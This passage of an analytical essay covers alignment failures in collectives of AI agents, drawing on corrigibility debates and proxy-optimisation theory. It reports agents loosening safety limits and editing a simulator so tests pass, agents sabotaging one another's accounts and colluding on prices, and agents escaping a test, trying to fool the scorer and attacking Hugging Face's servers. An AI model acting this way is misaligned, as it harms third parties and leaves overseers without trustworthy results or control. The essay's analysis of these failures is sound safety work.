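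A rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, the worker should probably break the vase if she has to, but perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and count that against taking them.

A collective has extra gaps where its members' instructions don't cover how their actions interact. In the boiler case, neither agent had instructions about what to do if the other was also removing a safety device. Some of the things that fill such gaps between people, such as concern for future income or reputation, would work badly here because an agent that stops existing when its task ends has neither to protect.

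Today's language models have learned a lot about human norms from text, so they could probably fill many gaps that a robot in 2018 could not. I expect most of them would avoid breaking the vase. But few human norms cover what one of 500 copies should do when it can't tell what the other 499 are doing.

The other members could fill the gaps instead, as experienced colleagues do for a new employee, but they might fill them badly. Vaid's agents were explicitly told not to cheat, yet many did after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. If a teammate's example can override an explicit instruction, it can surely also guide agents where they have no instruction.

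An outside authority might do better. In the comments under *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, readers discuss an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party had the power to correct the AI, it could use that power to escape the treaty. One commenter imagines making the AI answerable to a judiciary, which could be slower and more expensive than the AI because it wouldn't have to enforce the treaty itself. But someone would have to set up the judiciary, and the parties might disagree about how. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions.

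### Alignment on the inputs that occur

An incomplete value model does no harm in situations that never arise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes alignment on every physically possible input from alignment on the inputs a system will in fact receive. The second is easier to achieve, and Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies it to harmful attempts to gain power. An AI's goals only have to produce good results given the options, constraints and optimisation power it will really have, not if it becomes all-powerful.

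We trust people to behave well in situations they have never faced, based on what we know of them. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, says he can be quite confident that his best friend won't kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. With AI, developers can't safely test the most important cases. They can't give a system a real opportunity to take over to see whether it declines, so they have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in safer situations. As systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test.

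Carlsmith's standard also doesn't resolve some familiar worries. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* mentions an AI that has both long-term goals and scruples, and that looks for the nearest harmful strategy its scruples don't rule out.

Collectives add another difficulty because their members produce many of one another's inputs. The developers of a single system can estimate which inputs it will receive, and perhaps restrict them, but in a collective the inputs depend on how the members behave. Replacing one member could expose all the others to messages unlike any they have seen. Tests based on the old collective's messages would then be out of date, even for members that hadn't changed.

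Carlsmith's standard can still work despite this if all inputs from outside the collective are safe, and members who receive safe inputs send only messages that are safe for their recipients. An input is safe for a member if the member handles it well. Under these conditions, no member ever receives an unsafe input, however long the collective runs, so the developers don't need to worry about inputs that nobody inside or outside the collective will ever send.

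Real agents will only approximate this. Suppose each message has a 0.1% chance of moving a conversation from safe inputs to unsafe ones, and each message after that has a fixed chance of bringing it back. With a 50% chance of recovery, the conversation is unsafe about 0.2% of the time in the long run. With a 1% chance, it is unsafe about 9% of the time, and with no chance of recovery, it eventually becomes unsafe and stays that way. Reducing errors helps, but a lot depends on how readily the collective repairs them.

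### Whether partial alignment repairs itself

Christiano is optimistic that incomplete alignment can be repaired. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an agent that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that even an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants will know that she would want that idea to be more accurate. It will therefore help her correct it, and will try to build successors that share her preferences rather than its own distorted version of them.

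Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many imperfect starting points lead to an acceptable result. He also applies the idea to compound agents, which combine many AI systems. Their values may drift as they become more powerful, but he expects them to keep correcting the drift unless it is large enough to destroy their corrigibility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that losing a single component of human values could destroy nearly all the value of the future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which fills the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether anyone really does these things. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky accepts that not every loss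 would be this bad, but thinks that more than one would be. He also argues that the lost value would never return, because no remaining mind would want to restore it.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky describes minds that shape the whole future according to their own goals, and Christiano agrees that small errors in an agent's values can be disastrous if its deference depends on those values. An agent that defers to its overseer only because they share long-term values could become her adversary if their values diverged slightly.

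They disagree about whether an agent can treat the overseer's preferences, rather than its own copy of them, as the standard, and keep doing so as it becomes more capable. If it can, a value missing from the copy can still influence the future through the overseer; otherwise, that value may have no influence.

Christiano thinks this kind of deference is easy to learn. An agent doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme or unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a principle the agent might reconsider. Experiments on today's systems can't fully settle the disagreement,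 because it is partly about much more capable systems.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows how easily deference can fail when it rests on calculation. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games to which the off-switch game belongs, in which an AI has to learn a person's goals from her. The essay changes three of the off-switch game's assumptions:

- The game lasts many rounds. If the person rejects the AI's first proposal and tells it to switch off, it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes something else. Letting her answer "wait" as well as "switch off" solves this.
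- The person makes mistakes. Mistakes already weaken deference in a single round, and she is likely to make more of them when she has to judge long and complicated plans. Asking her about one small action at a time might solve this.
- The person's time is costly. Asking about every small action then becomes too expensive, so the AI sometimes acts without asking.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on CIRL, but it doesn't refute Christiano. He also thinks CIRL is vulnerable to small errors, and his own proposal is an agent that turns off simply because the overseer prefers it to. The failures in the essay are also fairly mild. The agents typically pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the person has just rejected.

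*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects more directly. It argues that in the original version of corrigibility, a corrigible agent lets engineers keep improving its other properties, but there is no basin around corrigibility itself, so nothing pulls the agent back if its corrigibility goes wrong. Christiano's version is different because the overseer wants the agent to be corrigible, so an agent that tracks her preferences has a reason to fix lapses in its deference, but only while it still tracks them.

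Christiano's argument applies to a collective only if the group as a whole seeks correction, and corrigible members don't guarantee that. Experiments on influence between agents give mixed evidence on whether groups correct themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent with a warning often talked another agent out of a harmful idea. But some of De Marzo and colleagues' groups stayed in a position their members disfavoured after the agents that had pushed them there were gone. I think partial alignment is likely to be stable in some collectives and not others, depending on what the members see and whom they listen to.

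### When many members share the context

Anderson argues that AI agents can be dangerous even if they adopt a harmful goal only in rare situations. Many warnings about AI catastrophe instead concern agents that secretly pursue the same harmful goal everywhere. For example, an agent might behave well except when it gets stuck on a task, and then seek a high score by any available means. If many agents share that situation, they may all start misbehaving at the same time without having planned to.

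Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, and on an average of one day in 1,000, each agent meets a context that makes it misbehave. If the agents meet these contexts independently, about one misbehaves each day. The developer is almost certain to see a case in the first week and can fix the problem while it is small. If all the agents meet the context on the same day, the average is still one misbehaving agent a day, but the chance of seeing any failure in the first week is 0.7%. On average, the first failure comes after nearly three years, and all 1,000 agents misbehave at once.

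Members that normally check one another may also fail together, so Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. He also warns that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) would not cover this danger if it relied on evidence that current models lack consistent goals across contexts. The agents need a shared goal only while the context lasts.

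Anderson accepts that failures of this kind are less risky than deliberate, coordinated scheming. The agents haven't prepared in advance, and removing one feature of their surroundings might stop them all. But agents that write to a shared memory or message board can keep giving one another the context that leads to the failure. During the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. It's unclear how much this mattered, since the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

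## How an incomplete model of human values produces misprioritised actions

A misprioritised action serves a real goal at the expense of something people would have put first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for software that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages fall, as the operator wanted, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

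The agent risks a blackout without aiming to cause one, because its value model omits that risk and reducing it would mean getting less of something the model includes. Several mathematical models show when such an omission does serious damage and when it is fairly harmless.

### Leaving a value out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who gives a robot an objective. The model represents the state of the world as a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, which makes it a subset proxy.

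"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score better, so it would not have settled. This holds even if the objective doesn't penalise the omitted attributes.

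For example, suppose a robot divides 12 units of resources among three goods. People value the result as the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The robot's objective is the same sum without the third good.

| Units of each good | Robot's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
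| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

People would get a true value of 1.26 from about 1.5 units of each good, so moving from the first row to the third is as bad for them as losing more than 60% of every good. The last step is the most lopsided, because it raises value for the robot by about 0.015 and lowers it for people by about 2.3.

Optimising the same objective can also help for a while. If the split starts at 2, 2 and 8, true value rises from 3.47 to 4.16 as the robot moves towards an even split. True value then declines, dropping below 3.47 once the third good falls to about one unit. Anyone who checked the results early would conclude that the objective worked.

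Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this pattern in a simulated recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. As the system optimises that objective, its true value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same thing eventually happens whichever pair of attributes the designers choose.

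### When the loss has no limit

How far true value can fall depends on a condition called compactness. For a given level of true value, the condition concerns the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow. Roughly, it holds if moving far enough in any one direction always leads out of this set, because the resources run out or the state becomes too bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the condition holds for every level, optimising any subset proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also prove that if the condition fails, some subset proxies do not have this effect.

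The condition is less unusual than it sounds because, under some technical assumptions, it holds whenever the benefit of spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The three goods meet this condition, and their true value falls without limit as the third good approaches zero.

Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, he imagines a world with amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so compactness holds. Maximising only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25.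 The lower limit on beauty prevents a disaster. The theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall much further, which may be no guide to a case where it can't.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. It no longer holds if we rescale true value to run from 0 to 1, even though this doesn't change which states are better. Yet an objective that counts only happiness still leads to the same corner, and people who started with 3 of each are still worse off.

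Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of some attribute the proxy omits. In that case, optimising the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. In that case, optimising the proxy for long enough is worse than doing nothing.

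Actual Balance is the more useful of the two because people can often say whether losing all of something would leave them worse off than now, whatever they gained in return. In the hospital with ten scheduling agents, many patients might accept never seeing the same surgeon twice if it halved waiting times, but few would accept being operated on without consent, whatever the benefit. The claim that human value is fragile means that many of its components are like consent, which is more plausible for some than for others.

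All of these results describe the end state of optimisation, but not how quickly a system reaches it. Neth also points out that other forces may stop a system from ever getting there, though he thinks relying on them would be unwise.

### Counting every value but weighing them wrongly

An objective that includes everything people value can still lead to the wrong priorities if it weights those things incorrectly. Suppose people value 2a + b, the system values a + 2b, and resources limit a + b to 10. The system puts all 10 units into b, which is worth 10 to people. An equal split would have been worth 15, and putting all 10 units into a would have been worth 20.

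Cross and colleagues prove that the worst result a tradeoff proxy of this kind can lead to is the state people value least among those where nobody can have more of one attribute without having less of another. In the example, these states run from 10 units of a to 10 units of b, and the worst is worth 10. A tradeoff proxy can't reduce the value to people to zero here, because a system that seeks more of every attribute doesn't waste resources. For a tradeoff proxy to reach the worst state of all, the set of possible states needs a shape that Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

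Wrong weights do less harm when people want some of each good. If people valued 2 ln a + ln b and the system maximised ln a + 2 ln b, it would choose about 3.3 units of a and 6.7 of b. People would be as well off as if they had chosen for themselves with 21% fewer resources. In the first version, the same reversal of weights was equivalent to losing half their resources. The loss is smaller here because a system whose objective has diminishing returns spreads resources across both goods even if its weights are poor, instead of putting everything into the good it ranks higher.

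However, giving a value far too little weight is, in practice, almost as bad as leaving it out. If the robot with three goods gave the third one a hundredth of its proper weight, it would leave about 0.06 units of that good, and true value would be 0.76.

### How little disagreement it takes

Cross and colleagues also ask how often a system can disagree with people before it could rank the worst state highest. If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong score is enough, as in the railway example. If some states are perfect, the system has to misjudge all of them as well as the worst one. With 1,000 states of which 100 are perfect, that takes 101 errors, or about 10%. People who would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes can therefore tolerate a less accurate system.

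In a world that varies continuously, for every test of this kind, some value model passes and still ranks the worst state highest, however small the margin of error and the rate at which the system may exceed it. Cross and colleagues build one by taking people's own values and, among other changes, adding a very narrow spike in value at the worst state.

This works only because the test puts no limit on the size of the rare errors. Suppose the system's scores were never off by more than d in any state. The state it scores highest would be at most 2d worse than the state people like best, because the system can overrate the first by at most d and underrate the second by at most d. A system with only small errors is therefore fairly safe, even if it makes them in every state, but a system with one large error may not be. Testers can only sample states, so they can show that large errors are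 rare but can't rule them out.

Cross and colleagues claim only that bad proxies exist, and they say that their spike is not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely a bad proxy is, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each value model. Assuming that training favours simple models doesn't settle this, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them.

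Marklund and colleagues make the stronger claim that virtually any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. By catastrophe they mean a result much worse than an untrained agent acting without any information would achieve. Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. This is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs as alternatives in case most prove unattainable. They suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent.

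That figure depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose that even a very able agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, that optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and that anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe. The theorem then requires only about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. It also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would stay enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Language models routinely generalise about human preferences, so this is the assumption I would most like to see tested.

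### Updating the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep updating the robot's objective. They assume that the robot reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to improve the objective. Without this assumption, the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Under the assumption, people gain from a short period of optimisation if the objective names the attributes that currently give them the most benefit per unit of resources. They have to update the objective before the robot changes the world much.

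People can do even better if the robot also leaves every omitted attribute alone. They then name two attributes at a time, the one that would benefit them most from extra resources and the one that would benefit them least. Suppose the three goods start at 1, 3 and 8 units, with a true value of 3.18:

1. The robot balances the first and third goods, giving 4.5, 3 and 4.5 units and a true value of 4.11.
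2. It balances the second and third, giving 4.5, 3.75 and 3.75 units and a true value of 4.15.
3. It balances the first and second, giving 4.125, 4.125 and 3.75 units and a true value within 0.003 of the best possible.

No objective along the way named more than two goods, yet the process comes as close to the best state as one likes.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much a change in each would matter to them. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. I think Neth is right about the full guarantee but a bit too pessimistic about the method. People often notice what has become scarce even if they can't list everything they value. A patient, for example, may not think about consent until somebody fails to ask for it.

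A less demanding version is to stop whenever things get worse, find a better objective and start again. Neth considers this plausible, but notes that harm may appear late or have another cause, and that the system has to let people switch it off. Even a short delay can matter a lot. Suppose the robot starts from 2, 2 and 8 units and moves half a unit a day out of the third good. True value peaks on the eighth day. If people see the effects a week late, they can't notice the peak until the fifteenth day, when the third good is down to half a unit and true value is 2.81, which is lower than if they had left the robot off.

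### Limiting optimisation pressure

Another remedy is to optimise less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend exploring quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the one it scores highest.

To see why this might help, suppose an agent has 1,000 options. It scores 990 of them correctly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It gives the other ten scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, but their true values average 0.5. Five of the ten therefore score higher than the true value of any option.

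| The agent picks at random from | Chance of a mistaken option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 options | 1% | 0.50 |
| The top 500 | 1.4% | 0.75 |
| The top 100 | 5% | 0.93 |
| The top 10 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Only the top one | 100% | 0.50 |

The agent's error rate stays at 1%, but how strongly it selects for its own errors varies. When this selection is strongest, the agent does no better than if it chose at random. If the options it misjudges were terrible, it would do much worse than random.

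The example depends on mistaken scores that can exceed the score of the best real option. If the ten mistaken scores had also been spread between 0 and 1, the top option would almost certainly be a good one, and more optimisation pressure would improve the result. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance, because its effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

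Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some objective and level of optimisation pressure give a better result than an uninformed agent, however little information people can provide. Developers already limit pressure by keeping a model close to its original version during training, or by stopping training early. But the theorem doesn't identify the right level or show that the improvement is large. An agent's own scores don't help find that level, since they are highest in the last row of the table.

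A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-ranked 10% of its options is at most ten times as likely to choose any particular option as an agent that picks at random from all of them. If random choice among all the options would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer would cause it at most one time in 100,000. This limit is useful only if random choice is already safe, so designers might restrict the options to things a sensible person would do. The agent would then rarely do anything that such a person wouldn't think of, which removes much of the reason for wanting a very capable agent.

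### Minimum levels for each value

People can also set a minimum for each value and let the system optimise above it. In the example with three goods, requiring at least one unit of the omitted good results in amounts of 5.5, 5.5 and 1, with a true value of 3.41. A minimum of three units gives a true value of 4.11, and a minimum of six gives 3.99. The best possible is 4.16, so even an inaccurate minimum can prevent most of the damage.

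Minimums work less well when the best allocation heavily favours one good. If 10 units are split between two goods and the result is 2a + b, a minimum of four units for each good raises the result from 10 to 14, but it also caps it at 16, when 20 was possible. The minimums also can't add up to more than the total available, so 12 units can't cover three minimums of five.

More importantly, a minimum works only if people know what to protect and can measure it. It is therefore a good remedy for values that everyone recognises but nobody can weigh against other values, such as consent. Even then, the system has a reason to meet the measure instead of the value. The hospital's agents could reach any required rate of consent by fabricating records of conversations that never took place.

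To protect values nobody has thought of, people would have to tell the system to leave everything they haven't named as it is. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because any gain in the objective is then a real gain for people. They accept that it will be hard in practice, since the list of things to leave alone is long and mostly unknown.

### How language models trade values against each other

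Researchers can look for tradeoff proxies in today's models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and calculated the outcome scores that best predicted each model's choices. The largest models were surprisingly consistent. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

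They then varied quantities to find exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If these rates guided the model's actions, they would be a clear case of a tradeoff proxy, because they count every life but give lives very different weights.

There are good reasons to doubt that the scores predict how the model would act. It was only choosing a letter, and nothing depended on its choice. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-scoring option over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the scores carry over to other questions, but it still only tests what the models say. They also note that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's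 people if someone asks directly. The denial may hide a real preference, or forcing a choice may create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise act on.

The calculation can also exaggerate small preferences. The researchers fit the value of N lives with a curve, a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A difference of 0.7a gives a rate of about two to one, and a difference of 2.3a gives about ten to one. A model that barely distinguishes ten lives from a hundred has a small a, so a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000, so I doubt that the answers reflect any real weighing of lives. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its rates may not carry over to its successors.

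Training can change how a model weighs one outcome against another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. A language model simulated the citizens, so the result shows that developers can change a model's priorities, but not that the new priorities were the right ones.

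Written instructions don't settle how much weight each value gets either. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers scored 12 models' answers from 0 to 6 on how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. They also tended to put different values first: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

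Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for their behaviour. All five broke the specification on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. This increase is surprising, because more varied answers should make it likelier that at least one is acceptable. The researchers conclude that the specification itself is often at fault. When they read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other or allow several interpretations.

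These rates don't describe ordinary use, because language models wrote the requests to force a conflict, and the researchers made many of them harder by giving the user strong opinions. Models also judged the answers, and each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. When all five models fail, the cause could be a shared habit from training rather than a fault in the specification. But the judges' disagreement supports part of the conclusion, since they all read the same specification. If careful readers can't agree on what it requires, a model that follows it faithfully still has to choose how to weigh the values.

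### What a collective adds

None of these studies modelled or tested a group of agents working together, so what follows is inference. A collective probably makes misprioritised actions more likely by increasing optimisation pressure and by leaving some values without an agent to look after them.

Limited optimisation is not compositional, because a collective can apply a lot of optimisation pressure even if no member does. Suppose an orchestrator asks for proposals from many agents like the earlier one with 1,000 options. Each agent is a quantilizer that picks at random from its top 100 options, so it has a 5% chance of proposing a mistaken option that outscores every sound one. If the orchestrator takes the highest-scoring proposal, it will choose such a mistaken option 40% of the time with ten independent agents and over 99% of the time with a hundred. The chance would stay at 5% if the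 orchestrator picked a proposal at random, or if the agents all proposed the same option every time.

More agents also leave less time for corrections. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating the objective works only if the world changes little between updates. If ten agents draw on the same resources ten times as fast as one, people have to update the agents' objectives ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

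The members may also neglect a value that they all recognise. Suppose a company puts one agent in charge of the first good and another in charge of the second. Both agents would acknowledge the third good if asked, but neither is responsible for it, and both can use its resources. The collective then behaves as though it had a subset proxy. This may have happened in the software team in which no member kept track of the ethical goal.

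Giving the third good its own agent would help, but it wouldn't ensure the right balance. If each agent takes as much as it can for its assigned good, the split depends on which agent is fastest or has the most access. The three goods might end up with 8, 3 and 1 units, for a true value of 3.18. A single system that weighted the goods 8 to 3 to 1 would choose the same split, so the collective has a tradeoff proxy whose weights nobody chose.

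## Misprioritised actions in observed collectives

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described groups of real agents that took misprioritised actions. In planned experiments at Anthropic, some agents sabotaged one another while rewriting a program, and others colluded over prices. Agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was an accident and had real victims.

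If an agent would have taken the same misprioritised action on its own, a developer can find the fault by testing one agent. Otherwise, only a test of the group will reveal it.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic had three copies of one model port a program's server code from Python, each to a different language. All three worked on the same code on the same machine, and at first they had no information about each other. The runs lasted up to four hours. Anthropic modelled the setup on behaviour it had seen in real use.

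Each agent could finish its job only by undoing the others' work. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended. Some ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, some in passivity, with all but one giving up, and some in a truce that all three accepted. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled.

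Agents could do a good deal of damage before reaching a truce. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can use force more quickly, and that capability and willingness to cooperate don't reliably go together. The 98% figure also covers only groups made up entirely of Mythos 5. Since a truce needs everyone's consent, a single Sonnet 4.6 agent might have prevented one.

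Anyone who asks for a program in a new language presumably also wants colleagues' work left intact, and wants to hear about a conflict before it escalates. The agents put finishing the job ahead of both. They seem to have been aware of what they were sacrificing. A Mythos Preview agent considering cutting off the others' access called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and an Opus 4.8 agent later admitted that it had "behaved badly". This looks more like a tradeoff proxy than a subset proxy, because the agents gave other people's work some weight, but too little while their own job was unfinished.

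The apology is weak evidence for this, because apologising requires no sacrifice and a language model's training data contains many apologies. The agents that gave back access after winning are better evidence, because doing so put their own goal at risk.

Some of the peaceful endings had a different fault. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions, though those users may have had good reasons for their choice unrelated to performance. This is closest to incomplete correction, because the agents settled a question that people should have had the chance to decide. In many other episodes that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked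 for a human to step in, as an aligned collective would.

The sabotage needed a second party, but that party may not have had to be another AI. The same agent might have treated a human colleague's changes in the same way, and Anthropic describes no test of this. It would also help to know what one agent does when it receives all three instructions. It would see at once that they conflict, and would probably ask which to follow. If so, much of the problem came from dividing the instructions among agents that couldn't see one another's, as in the boiler case, although these agents had hours to find out what the others had been told.

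Anderson expects such conflicts to become more surprising if training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, because a small mistake in the instructions might then start one.

### Sellers that match one another's prices

Anthropic's pricing game, in which sellers with identical costs matched one another's prices, is a Bertrand game. Buyers go to whoever is cheapest. If the game is played only once, each seller can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so competition pushes the price down to about cost.

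Sellers that meet repeatedly have a reason to hold back. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, but the price then falls to cost and nobody earns anything again. As before, let γ be the weight on the next round relative to this one. If the game has no known last round, matching the others' price is worth (1/n)/(1 − γ) and undercutting them is worth 1, so matching is at least as good when

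γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, γ must be at least two thirds, and with eight it must be at least seven eighths. Sellers patient enough to meet this condition can keep the price high without communicating.

The agents pursued their goal of profit sensibly. In the first round, an agent with a private channel to the others warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". An objective that counts only profit is a subset proxy because it leaves out the law and the buyers, who would pay less if the agents competed.

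In most countries competitors may not legally agree on minimum prices, and an employee told to maximise profit would be expected to know that. The agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices anyway. Matching a rival's public price without an agreement is usually legal, and human sellers do it too, so whether the agents without a private channel misprioritised anything again depends on whom the group should serve.

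The evidence that the agents colluded is also weaker than it seems. Anthropic reports that their prices matched to the penny, but not how high the prices were, and competition between sellers with identical costs would also produce identical prices. If the goods cost 10, a shared price of 15 would suggest something like a cartel, but a shared price of 10.01 would be a very good deal for buyers. Anthropic presumably saw the prices before calling this collusion, but readers can't check them. Anthropic also doesn't say which models played or how many times it ran the game.

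Collusion takes more than one seller, but the willingness to collude seems to have come from individual agents. The warning about a price war came in the first round, before there was a majority for an agent to conform to. A developer could probably detect this willingness by testing one agent against a scripted rival that proposes a minimum price.

Similar agents cooperated at the expense of buyers, but agents that think alike don't always cooperate when it would help them. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does badly if they all betray. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

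Training can make a large difference to collusion. According to Anderson, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent open agreements between sellers, but silent price-matching may be harder to remove because each seller is only responding sensibly to prices it can see.

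### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents gained control of some of its servers and copied private data.

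Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that the scorer, the program that marked their answers, would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. The scorer made no such check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

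The agents prioritised getting a passing mark over two things that mattered far more to people. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, which it could not have learned from a mark obtained by cheating. Hugging Face wanted to keep outsiders out of its servers and its customers' data.

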